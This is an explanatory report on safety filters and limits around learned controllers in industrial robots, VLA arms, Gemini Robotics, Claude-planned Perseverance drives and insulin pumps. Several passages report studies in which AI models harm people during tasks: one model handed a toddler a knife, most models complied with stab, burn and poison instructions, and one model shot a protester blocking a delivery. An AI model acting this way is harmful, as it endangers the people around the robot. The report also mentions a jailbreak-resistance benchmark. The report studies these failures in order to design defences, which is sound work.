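ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as "an incomplete machine". Part 2 covers the whole installation and, according to The Robot Report, emphasises risk assessment. The 2025 edition of Part 2 absorbed an earlier specification for robots that share their workspace with people, as the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions explains. It describes three arrangements:

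- In *hand-guided control*, a person leads the robot by hand.
- In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot has to stop before it can touch anyone.
- In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people, but only gently.

Limits on force are also limits on speed. If an arm knocks against a hand that gives way like a spring, the peak force is roughly

F = v√(mk),

where v is the speed of contact, m is an effective mass that depends on the arm and the hand, and k is the stiffness of the hand. With invented values of 4 kg and 40,000 N/m, contact at 0.25 m/s produces 100 N, about the weight of a 10 kg bag, and contact at 1 m/s produces 400 N. If the arm traps the hand against a table, the motors can keep pushing after the first impact, so the robot also has to detect excessive force and stop.

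For separation monitoring, engineers calculate how far the person and the robot could travel towards each other before the robot has stopped. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the robot's reaction time, t_s is its stopping time and d_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C is a margin for measurement errors and for an arm that reaches ahead of the body. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 s.

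| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Margins | | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | | about 1.1 m |

Like Mobileye's formula for cars, this one depends on assumptions about other people. Someone running at 3 m/s would need a separation of 1.65 m. The formula also doesn't protect a person who walks into a robot that has already stopped. Every additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm, which matters a good deal if a large neural network has to detect the person.

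Humanoid robots fit this scheme less well. The scope of ISO's Part 1 excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public, so a humanoid covered by the standard in a factory could lose that coverage in a kitchen. The US standards body ANSI notes that engineers can still use the principles for non-industrial robots. Humanoids are also harder to stop safely. If one cuts its motors mid-step, it falls, and a 1.7 m humanoid can land on someone standing 1.1 m away. Its safe state is a balanced stance, which requires working motors and software.

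### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A robot that stops whenever anything is within a metre can't tidy a crowded table. Researchers therefore put a *safety filter* between the vision-language-action model (VLA) and the motors. The filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot clear of obstacles. It works on one command at a time, unlike the checks on the Mars rover Perseverance's routes, which cover a whole plan before the rover carries it out.

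Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. In the simplest case, h is the distance to an obstacle minus a margin. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the gain α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the VLA proposed.

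If an arm has a spare distance h of 0.3 m and the gain is 2 per second, it can approach the obstacle at no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. The filter reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s and leaves a command of 0.5 m/s, or any movement away from the obstacle, unchanged. With 0.1 m to spare, the limit is 0.2 m/s. An arm that starts with 0.3 m to spare and always moves at the limit has 11 cm left after half a second and 4 cm after one second, and in theory the spare distance never reaches zero.

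The filter restricts only the part of the movement that brings the arm closer to the obstacle. If the VLA outputs a velocity of 1 m/s at 45° to the obstacle, the approach speed is 0.71 m/s. The filter cuts that to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 0.71 m/s, so the arm moves past the obstacle. If the obstacle itself approaches at 0.4 m/s, the arm may approach it at only 0.2 m/s.

A higher gain α lets the arm work closer to obstacles but requires stronger braking. An arm that follows the limit has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 0.6 m/s, that is 1.2 m/s² with a gain of 2 and 6 m/s² with a gain of 10. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the robot starts in a safe position, measures distances correctly and carries out the filtered commands exactly.

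### Filters around VLAs on real arms

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested such a filter around π0.5, a publicly available VLA. At the start of each task, a vision-language model names the object the arm must not touch, such as a bottle. A detector finds the object in the camera images, and the system uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around it. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five more ellipsoids and keeps them away from the object, with a gain of 10. It corrects commands 20 times a second and updates the object's position every fifth step.

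The real robot, a small SO-101 tabletop arm, placed objects while a bottle or box blocked its path. The simulation included a stationary hazard and five patterns of movement.

| Test | Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, 16 attempts each | touched the hazard | 11 | 3 |
| | completed the task | 13 | 11 |
| Simulation | moved the hazard by more than 1 mm | 65.6% | 27.3% |
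| | touched the hazard | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| | completed the task | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| | completed it without moving the hazard | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In simulation, the filter changed about a quarter of all commands, but this figure doesn't show how many of the changes were needed. Task completion barely fell, but the types of failure changed. In a separate simulated test with stationary hazards, the share of attempts in which the arm avoided the hazard but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with the five ellipsoids. For a robot near people, an unfinished task is usually better than a collision, though the robot's owner may be dissatisfied.

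Some of the remaining collisions came from perception. When the hazard moved 30 cm away during the task, the arm disturbed it in 46.0% of attempts without a filter and in 22.4% with the complete system. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced this only to 18.4%, so better perception would not have prevented all the collisions. The filter had other gaps. For example, the elbow and upper arm had no ellipsoids, and when no command satisfied all the constraints, the filter let the VLA's original command through. This is a poor fallback because it removes the protection when the filter can find no safe movement. Stopping would often be safer, although a moving object can still hit a stationary arm.

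The filter also depends on learned components to identify what to avoid. In 6 of 624 attempts, the vision-language model produced a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) extended the protection to the robot's whole body and any object in its grip, which matters when the arm is holding something long. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, their filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. They also ran the filter on a real Franka FR3 arm among moving obstacles, with people interfering.

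On the same benchmark, Agarwal's filter raised the share from 16.6% to 73.0%. The different starting points suggest that the two set-ups weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter prevented about 89% of collisions on net, and Agarwal's about 68%, a measure close to hazard coverage. Both results are far better than having no filter but well short of the mathematical guarantee.

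### Layers around Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are VLAs that run on many different robots, and physical limits depend on the hardware. The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* therefore recommends supplementing the VLA with an "embodied reasoning" model that checks whether an action makes sense and whether it could hurt someone, and with hardware-specific, safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. This leaves much of the rule-based protection to whoever builds the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes similar layers, from reasoning about safety to collision avoidance that the system triggers "when needed".

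DeepMind gave the reasoning model a larger role in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the new version, ER 2, is better at detecting people nearby and can call a safety function that stops the robot if someone comes too close. DeepMind introduced a benchmark with it, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when uncertain.

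This reverses the usual arrangement, because a network decides when the safety function runs. If the network misses a person, the function does nothing. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would still need a separate scanner and controller to enforce the 1.1 m distance in the example.

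Reaction time is another reason to keep them. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an average error of 0.96 s when the model locates events in video. Noticing a person is a different task, but if the robot in the example took 1 s to react instead of 0.1 s, the minimum distance would grow from 1.1 m to 3.4 m.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November release as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. DeepMind also released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether robot systems resist prompts designed to get around their safety training. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, and 96% success in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz. Neither figure measures collisions, interventions or needless stops, and the 4%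 of failures in the pilot could be anything from a dropped part to a dangerous movement.

### Gentle movements with the wrong object

A robot that pours drain cleaner into a drinking glass at 0.1 m/s can comply with every limit on speed, force and distance, because the movement is the same as for pouring water. The action is dangerous because drain cleaner is poisonous and someone may drink from the glass, but the safety controller has no information about the liquid or what the glass is for.

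Separation monitoring rules out every handover, including that of a knife. A robot that passes things to people has to rely on force limits instead, and the harm that a given force does depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 50 N over a square centimetre is a firm poke, but the same push over a square millimetre of blade produces a hundred times the pressure. In a conventional installation, engineers can assess the risk with the one tool the robot uses, whereas a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model may pick up a sponge and then a knife within a minute.

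DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise such dangers, and some of its questions draw on real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores the answers by how often a model's verdict of safe or unsafe matches a human judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark together with "constitutions", written rules that a model receives as guidance. A learned model has to interpret these rules, so they are not checkers in the way the panda's code is.

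That score can hide missed hazards. If 90 of 100 scenes are safe, a model that always answers "safe" gets 90% right and has a hazard coverage of zero. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the second version of the benchmark includes generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, and it tests whether models perceive the risk and trigger an intervention. In one example on DeepMind's safety page, a model identifies a risk of electric shock and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

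A model can answer such questions well and still act unsafely when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then through the controls of a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always safe. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of the everyday failure rate. The gap between the two tests is still a strong reason not to treat a high score on written questions as evidence that a robot's hazards are covered.

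Deliberately harmful instructions are a separate problem, since the model may understand the scene and still comply. For the RoboHarm benchmark, the group Robocurve connected GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 to real two-armed robots and asked them to perform five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The article concludes that the machine needs its own limits. That is right for violent movements, but a force limit would do little to stop an arm from mixing two chemicals.

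A robot can also harm people when nobody has asked it to. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with an armed simulated robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked the entrance, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Limits on force and distance may not prevent such shootings, because a robot can pull a trigger with little force and from far away.

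*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes learned filters that take constraints stated in words, including constraints on the order of a robot's actions. The filters reduced collisions compared with no filter, but collision rates stayed high on a grabbing task and a wiping task when the filters had to work from images instead of exact object positions. Because these filters are learned, like Waymo's AI-based validation layer, engineers have to measure their coverage.

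Hand-written rules can stop errors of meaning when engineers express the meaning as something code can test. A delivery robot can't shoot anyone if its control software has no command to fire a weapon. A robot that pours liquids can scan the barcode on each bottle and refuse any that isn't on the list for the task. This check can fail if someone has mislabelled a bottle or refilled it with something else.

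## Perseverance on Mars: checking routes drawn by a language model

Unlike the filters on robot arms, most checks on a Mars rover's route take place before the rover moves, because engineers can't intervene once it has set off. A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover Perseverance, therefore sends it a list of *waypoints*, fixed locations where it takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners had always chosen the waypoints, usually placing them no more than 100 m apart.

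In December 2025, JPL gave that job to Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, for two drives. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

### From orbital images to rover commands

Claude worked on Earth and never controlled the wheels. JPL's engineers gave it material from their years of driving the rover, high-resolution images from a satellite orbiting Mars, and slope data from elevation models. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its draft and revised the waypoints, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, a command language that JPL developed for earlier Mars rovers.

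Claude's criticism of its own draft may well have improved the route, but it is a weak check because the same model used the same images both times. Neither the draft nor the revision would account for a rock too small to see from orbit.

On 10 December, human drivers planned the first stretch of the route from pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. The engineers also changed part of Claude's route before sending it. JPL's announcement therefore slightly overstates the AI's role when it says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners".

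### Simulation first, then the engineers

JPL ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (readings the rover reports about itself). JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

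A simulation of this kind can catch mistakes that are hard to see in the text of a plan. For example, two waypoints may each be on safe ground while the arc between them crosses a ledge. Engineers can correct the plan and rerun the simulation as often as they like, whereas a real drive over the ledge could end the mission.

The 500,000 variables indicate how detailed the simulation is, not what share of dangerous routes it would reject. Its readings won't help if it assumes firm ground and the real ground is soft. The simulator also needs a terrain map, and if the map of a distant stretch comes from the same orbital images that Claude used, neither can detect hazards that the images don't show. Waymo's validation layer may similarly miss the same hazards as its planner.

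The engineers had images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude lacked. These gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the engineers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor but doesn't say whether the original route would have put a wheel in the sand, so this change may have prevented an accident or just made the route tidier.

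### The rover's clearance test

Perseverance makes the last check itself, using its navigation software, AutoNav. As the rover drives, AutoNav photographs the ground with a pair of cameras, then uses hand-written geometric calculations to build a height map and choose a path to the next waypoint.

*AutoNav* first generates many short candidate paths. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes a version in which the rover can start with any of 14 turns on the spot and then follow two 3 m arcs, with 11 choices for each. That gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each about 6 m long. The software ranks them by a weighted sum of costs, then tests the best ones for clearance.

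Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, explain the clearance test, called ACE. An exact calculation of how six wheels on a jointed suspension would settle on rough ground takes many repeated steps, which is too slow for the rover's computer. ACE calculates the worst case instead:

1. For each position along the path, it draws a box around every place where each wheel might touch the ground.
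2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box.
3. It works out the most extreme tilt, suspension angles and body height that any combination of those wheel heights could produce.
4. It rejects the position if the worst case breaks a limit on ground clearance, tilt, suspension angle or the height range within a wheel's box.

Suppose the rover's underside is 60 cm above its wheels' contact points. The lowest ground in each wheel box is 10 cm below the surrounding level, and a rock under the body rises 35 cm above it. If every wheel sank to the lowest point, the gap would be 60 − 10 − 35 = 15 cm. With a limit of 20 cm, ACE rejects the position, although the wheels might actually stay level and leave 25 cm. (These numbers are invented, and the real calculation includes tilt.)

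Otsu and colleagues accept such false alarms because nobody can repair a rover on Mars, but they wanted fewer of them. The older software treated the rover as a disc and didn't allow for straddling even a low rock. In simulations where rocks covered 10% of the ground, a rover with an older-style planner reached a goal 20 m away in only 40% of runs. With ACE, the rover succeeded in at least 95% of runs at up to 15% rock cover, though the rate fell sharply at 20% cover.

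ACE's bounds are only as reliable as the height map. In simulation with perfect terrain data, the rover's true state always stayed within them. When Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover 130 m over slopes on Earth, its true state stayed within the bounds in 98.74% of samples. Camera errors caused the exceptions, which fell outside the bounds by up to about 3° of tilt and 12 mm of clearance. Adding a 15 mm margin to the measured heights raised the figure to 100%.

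Most of the samples involved no danger, so that isn't hazard coverage. A 12 mm error in the bound matters only when the clearance is already close to the limit. The 100% is also slightly optimistic, since it comes from the same 130 m that showed how large a margin the rover needed.

### Where the driven path left the plan

NASA's map of the 10 December drive shows the path that Claude's waypoints would have produced and the path the rover took. The two differ partly because people planned the first stretch. AutoNav could also choose its own way between waypoints, but only within "keep-in zones" marked on the map.

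NASA doesn't say how far the two paths diverged, and a detour doesn't prove that Claude's route was unsafe. AutoNav may leave a planned line to avoid a rock or because it rates another path as slightly better. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation of the options the software evaluated from moment to moment, which the rover's drivers use to understand why it chose one path over another. JPL could therefore count the detours that avoided a real hazard, but it hasn't published a count.

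An earlier drive suggests these detours can matter a lot. While crossing a boulder field in 2023, Perseverance found hazards that weren't visible in satellite images, and its route grew to 759 m, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*. A planner working only from orbital images, human or not, depends on the rover to find such rocks.

The four checks are quite different in kind:

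| Check | Kind | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | simulation | ground that behaves differently from the model |
| Engineers' review | human judgement | hazards the images don't show |
| Keep-in zones | hand-written rule | hazards inside the zones |
| Clearance test | hand-written rule | soft ground, errors in the height map |

The rules also depend on human judgement, because people choose the limits. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover climbed and explored the crater rim with increased tolerances for tilt and slip between September 2024 and December 2025, a period that includes both of Claude's drives.

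### Soft sand

A smooth patch of sand can pass every geometric test and still trap a rover. In 2009, the rover Spirit's wheels broke through a crust and got stuck in the loose sand hidden underneath, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. A height map shows the shape of the crust but not its strength, and a simulator would have needed data about the sand to predict the accident.

Experience with similar ground isn't always enough either. On its 709th Martian day, the rover Curiosity drove into a field of large sand ripples called Hidden Valley and slipped more than it had on other ripples. The rover took a few days to get back to the entrance, and the mission decided to avoid large ripple fields from then on, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). A simulator calibrated on the earlier ripples would probably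 have underestimated the slip, as the drivers did.

A rover can measure slip while it drives by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far the camera images show it has moved. If the wheels turn far enough for 10 m and the rover advances 7 m, the slip is 0.3. A limit on slip can stop the rover before it digs itself in deeper, but only after its wheels have reached the bad ground.

In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict slip from a distance, using images and slip measurements from about 500 Martian days of Perseverance's driving. They then tested it on 35 other days. The network flagged about 70% of the hazardous pixels, and about 84% of the pixels it flagged were hazardous. The hazardous pixels included protruding rocks as well as the ground with the most slip, so the 70% is not a detection rate for sand traps.

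Chiu and colleagues' design adds the network's estimates to AutoNav's cost map and blocks any cell whose estimate is too high. The clearance test still runs afterwards, so the network can add warnings that the hand-written rules cannot provide, without being able to disable those rules. The evidence for this combination is thin so far, since it was tested on a rover on Earth, mainly on flat ground with large rocks, which geometric checks already handle well.

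### Why Mars is a favourable case

Checking a plan in advance suits a Mars rover unusually well. Claude wrote the route in a specialised command language, and JPL's engineers already worked daily with a simulator that could execute those commands. A language-model agent with access to a company's email and databases can take actions whose effects no simulator covers, so its designers rely more on gates that check each tool call.

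Perseverance has a top speed of about 152 m an hour (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*). At that speed it needs more than two minutes to cover the 6 m that AutoNav plans ahead, a distance that a car at 90 km/h covers in a quarter of a second. If no path passes the tests, the rover can stop and wait for instructions while its nuclear generator supplies power. Stopping is therefore a good safe state on firm ground, but it doesn't rescue a rover that has already sunk into sand.

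The engineers have hours to review a route before the drive, but their time is limited. Verma, a roboticist on the rover team, says planning three days of driving at once is difficult because the team has to create and evaluate three times as many path segments in a single planning day, without knowing exactly where each day's drive will end. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will cut route-planning time in half. The team could use the time saved to check routes more carefully, but Anthropic expects them to use it for more drives and more science.

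### What two drives can show

The two drives show that Claude can write a usable route and that JPL can fit it into its normal procedures, but they are far too few to show how often such a route would fail. If each drive had an independent 78% chance of going badly wrong, both would still succeed about 5% of the time. Nobody thinks the risk is near that high, but that confidence comes from the checks and the rover's history rather than from these two drives.

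They show even less about hazard coverage, because JPL hasn't reported whether Claude's routes contained any dangerous errors or which check found them.

Perseverance's longer driving history is better evidence. By October 2026 the rover had driven more than 45 km, over 90% of it with AutoNav evaluating the terrain, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). But human planners chose nearly all of those routes and kept the rover away from ground they distrusted. Chiu and colleagues found that high slip was rare in the driving data, which partly reflects that caution. AutoNav's record therefore comes mostly from catching hazards that human planners missed. If Claude made different mistakes, such as routing the rover over more sand ripples, the same onboard checks could catch a smaller share of them.

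JPL could measure this on Earth without risking the rover. Engineers could have Claude plan routes across ground that Perseverance has already crossed, add errors to some of them, and count how many errors the simulation and the reviewers catch. Errors involving boulders and steep slopes would be easy to add. Errors involving soft sand would be harder, because there are few recorded drives through it.

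NASA does not appear to have announced a third drive planned by Claude. In August 2026, Brown described the December drives as two demonstrations, and in October JPL wrote that AutoNav steers between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

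## Insulin pumps: dose limits around a neural network

Unlike the rover, which can stop and wait for instructions, an insulin pump can't undo a dose it has already delivered. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) from the blood into body tissues, so they have to inject it. In *automated insulin delivery*, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose, usually every five minutes, and a pump delivers it.

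Too much insulin can kill within hours, whereas too little can take days, because severely low glucose can cause seizures and loss of consciousness (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, *GlucOS*, 2024). Injected insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026), and some of it can remain active for up to six hours. The sensor adds further delay because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells rather than in the blood.

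Stopping the pump is a useful temporary fallback but not a safe state. If glucose is already low, earlier doses keep lowering it, and the person has to eat sugar. If the pump stays off too long, glucose climbs to dangerous levels. The usual goal is for glucose to be between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) at least 70% of the time and below 70 less than 4% of the time.

### Four common limits

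Engineers can put several simple rules between the controller and the pump:

- A maximum dose caps each dose.
- A maximum change limits how far a dose can differ from the previous one.
- A cap on *insulin on board*, the insulin still active in the body, keeps reasonable doses from adding up to a dangerous total.
- *Low-glucose suspension* stops or reduces delivery when glucose is low or about to be.

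The cap on insulin on board needs a model, because no sensor measures that quantity. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, estimate it with two imaginary compartments that the insulin passes through in turn:

dC₁/dt = u − KC₁

dC₂/dt = K(C₁ − C₂)

insulin on board = C₁ + C₂

Here u is the delivery rate and K determines how quickly the body uses the insulin. At a constant delivery rate, both compartments settle at u/K, so insulin on board settles at 2u/K. If a patient needs a background supply of 1 unit (U) an hour and K is 1 per hour, a value made up for this example, insulin on board settles at 2 U. Bertachi and colleagues set the cap at 1.3 times the background level by day and 1.1 times at night, which here gives 2.6 U and 2.2 U. They let the cap rise after a meal if glucose stays high. In simulation, their method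 reduced the time patients spent with low glucose.

Low-glucose suspension depends on the sensor. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, note that pressure on the sensor, mostly at night, can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes. The pump may then stop insulin delivery needlessly, though such a short pause usually does little harm. Blauw and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as the patient's preset background rate, if no readings arrive for more than 10 to 20 minutes.

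### Projecting a dose onto its limits

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, put the first two limits around a learned planner. A neural network predicts how glucose will respond to a series of doses, and a search program looks for the series with the best predicted outcome. A "Safety Layer" then clamps the first dose, or *projects* it onto the permitted range. A dose a is permitted if

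0 ≤ a ≤ a_max and |a − a_prev| ≤ Δ,

where a_max is the maximum dose, a_prev is the previous dose and Δ is the maximum change.

Suppose the previous dose was 0.5 U, the planner proposes 2.0 U, the maximum dose is 1.5 U and the maximum change between doses is 0.4 U. The dose limit alone would allow 1.5 U, but the change limit allows only 0.1 to 0.9 U, so the pump delivers 0.9 U. If the planner keeps proposing 2.0 U, the next two doses are 1.3 U and 1.5 U.

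The limit on change also slows reductions in dose. If the planner proposes no insulin because glucose is falling, the pump in the example still delivers 0.1 U. The limits in the study were 3.0 U per dose and a change of 0.75 U every five minutes. If the planner switched to proposing zero after a maximum dose, the pump would still deliver 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 U before stopping, a total of 4.5 U more than the planner proposed. A rule that always permitted a cut to zero would avoid this.

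Those limits are also loose enough to allow a fatal overdose. Starting from zero, a planner could deliver 31.5 U in an hour, about two-thirds of what the simulated patients used in a day, without breaking either limit. Zhang and colleagues stress that staying within the limits does not guarantee a safe glucose level, and their results support this. On average, the ten simulated patients spent 3.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, just within the goal. The worst-affected fifth spent 11.0% of the time there, or about 2.6 hours a day. When 5% of sensor readings were missing at random, that figure rose to 37.4%, although every dose was within the limits.

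In the analysed run, the layer changed every proposed dose, by 1.665 U on average. This was roughly ten times the patients' average dose of about 0.16 U per five-minute step. Projection moves an out-of-range proposal to an edge of the permitted range, so the limits determined every dose in that run.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the limits may have been too tight, the planner too aggressive, or both. The search method may also have contributed, because it projects each candidate dose before evaluating it. Proposals of 2.0 U and 5.0 U score the same if the layer would cut both to 0.9 U, so an intervention rate of 100% doesn't measure how many dangerous doses the layer stopped. When the researchers matched the limits to each patient's insulin sensitivity and risk, the layer changed 72% of doses, by 0.86 U on average, and time below 70 mg/dL fell to 3.2%.

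### A budget for extra insulin

GlucOS, built by Venugopalan and colleagues, limits how much extra insulin a neural network can give over several hours. Much as in Simplex, a simple controller runs beside the network and calculates doses from recent glucose readings and insulin deliveries. The researchers reason that all correct controllers deliver the same total over a long enough period and differ mainly in timing, so they let the network give up to three hours' worth of background insulin more than the simple controller would.

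For the patient who needs 1 U an hour, the budget is 3 U. If the network has given 2.8 U more over the past three hours than the simple controller would have, it can exceed the simple controller's dose by only another 0.2 U, and GlucOS reduces any larger request to that limit. If the network gives extra insulin for a meal the patient doesn't eat, the body's own glucose production uses up the excess over the next three hours. Glucose may still fall too low in the meantime, but the budget limits how far it falls.

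Venugopalan and colleagues tested the clamp on 21 simulated patients, first with a good network and then with one that multiplied every dose by ten.

| Controller | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Good network, no clamp | 88.4% |
| Good network, clamped | 86.8% |
| Simple controller alone | 82.5% |
| Tenfold doses, clamped | 78.2% |
| Tenfold doses, no clamp | 0% |

The clamp prevented a lethal overdose, and the resulting control was about four percentage points worse than the simple controller's. It reduced the good network's performance only slightly on average, but adolescents lost most of the network's advantage over the simple controller. Their time in range was 85.2% with the unclamped network, 82.4% with the clamp and 82.0% with the simple controller.

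A tenfold overdose is an extreme error. The researchers acknowledge that subtler attacks are possible but did not test them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the budget works against a network that gives slightly too much insulin for days.

They also used formal proofs to check the code that delivers insulin, and found nine bugs. The bugs were in seemingly less critical parts, such as user settings, that interacted with the dosing code, and none was in the core algorithms. One person has used the complete system to dose insulin since November 2023.

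### Networks that imitate a controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia have let neural networks control real patients' insulin pumps. The networks replace an existing controller that uses *model predictive control*: it simulates the effects of possible doses and chooses the best. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains that this takes a lot of computing for a small device that shares its battery with a pump. A network that has learned to reproduce the controller's doses needs far less computing.

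In the first trial, 15 adults each used a neural network and the original controller in turn. *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes one group that used the network for 18 hours and then switched to the original controller. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the original, and that time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed a sixth of the computation that the original controller did.

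The next system, AIDANET, is meant to work without users announcing their meals. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which six adults used AIDANET for one week and their usual commercial system for another. AIDANET's network took up 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. In a comparison with the original algorithm, 99% of its doses were within 0.0317 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

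*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), the trial's report, gives a time in range of 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% (about 23 minutes a day) with AIDANET and 0.9% (about 13 minutes a day) with usual care. Six people are too few to show whether either difference is real.

The 99% figure measures how well the network imitates the original, including any mistakes the original makes. Small differences can also add up. An excess of 31.7 thousandths of a unit every five minutes comes to 0.38 U an hour, more than a third of the background supply in the earlier example, though errors in both directions would mostly cancel out. The perfect match below 70 mg/dL is reassuring, but the insulin that causes a low usually enters the body earlier, while glucose is still normal or high.

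Limits outside the controller matter more when a neural network replaces model predictive control. Model predictive control can enforce a maximum dose while it searches for the best one. A network trained on the resulting doses will probably stay below that maximum in familiar situations, but its training doesn't enforce the limit in unfamiliar ones. An engineer has to build the limit into the network's output or put it in separate code.

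The summaries of the Virginia trials don't specify which limits act outside the network. BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* describes a "Bolus Priming System", but it adds insulin when it recognises a meal. As another check, people monitored participants remotely during a week at home, which followed about 36 hours in a hotel, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET*.

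### Deliberate faults in two controllers

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested what rule-based monitors catch when a controller malfunctions. They corrupted variables inside two conventional controllers, one of them the open-source program OpenAPS. The faults set a variable to zero, froze it, pushed it to its highest or lowest permitted value, or added or subtracted an amount. They ran 882 faults on each of 20 simulated patients, for a total of 17,640 runs, each covering about 12 hours without meals.

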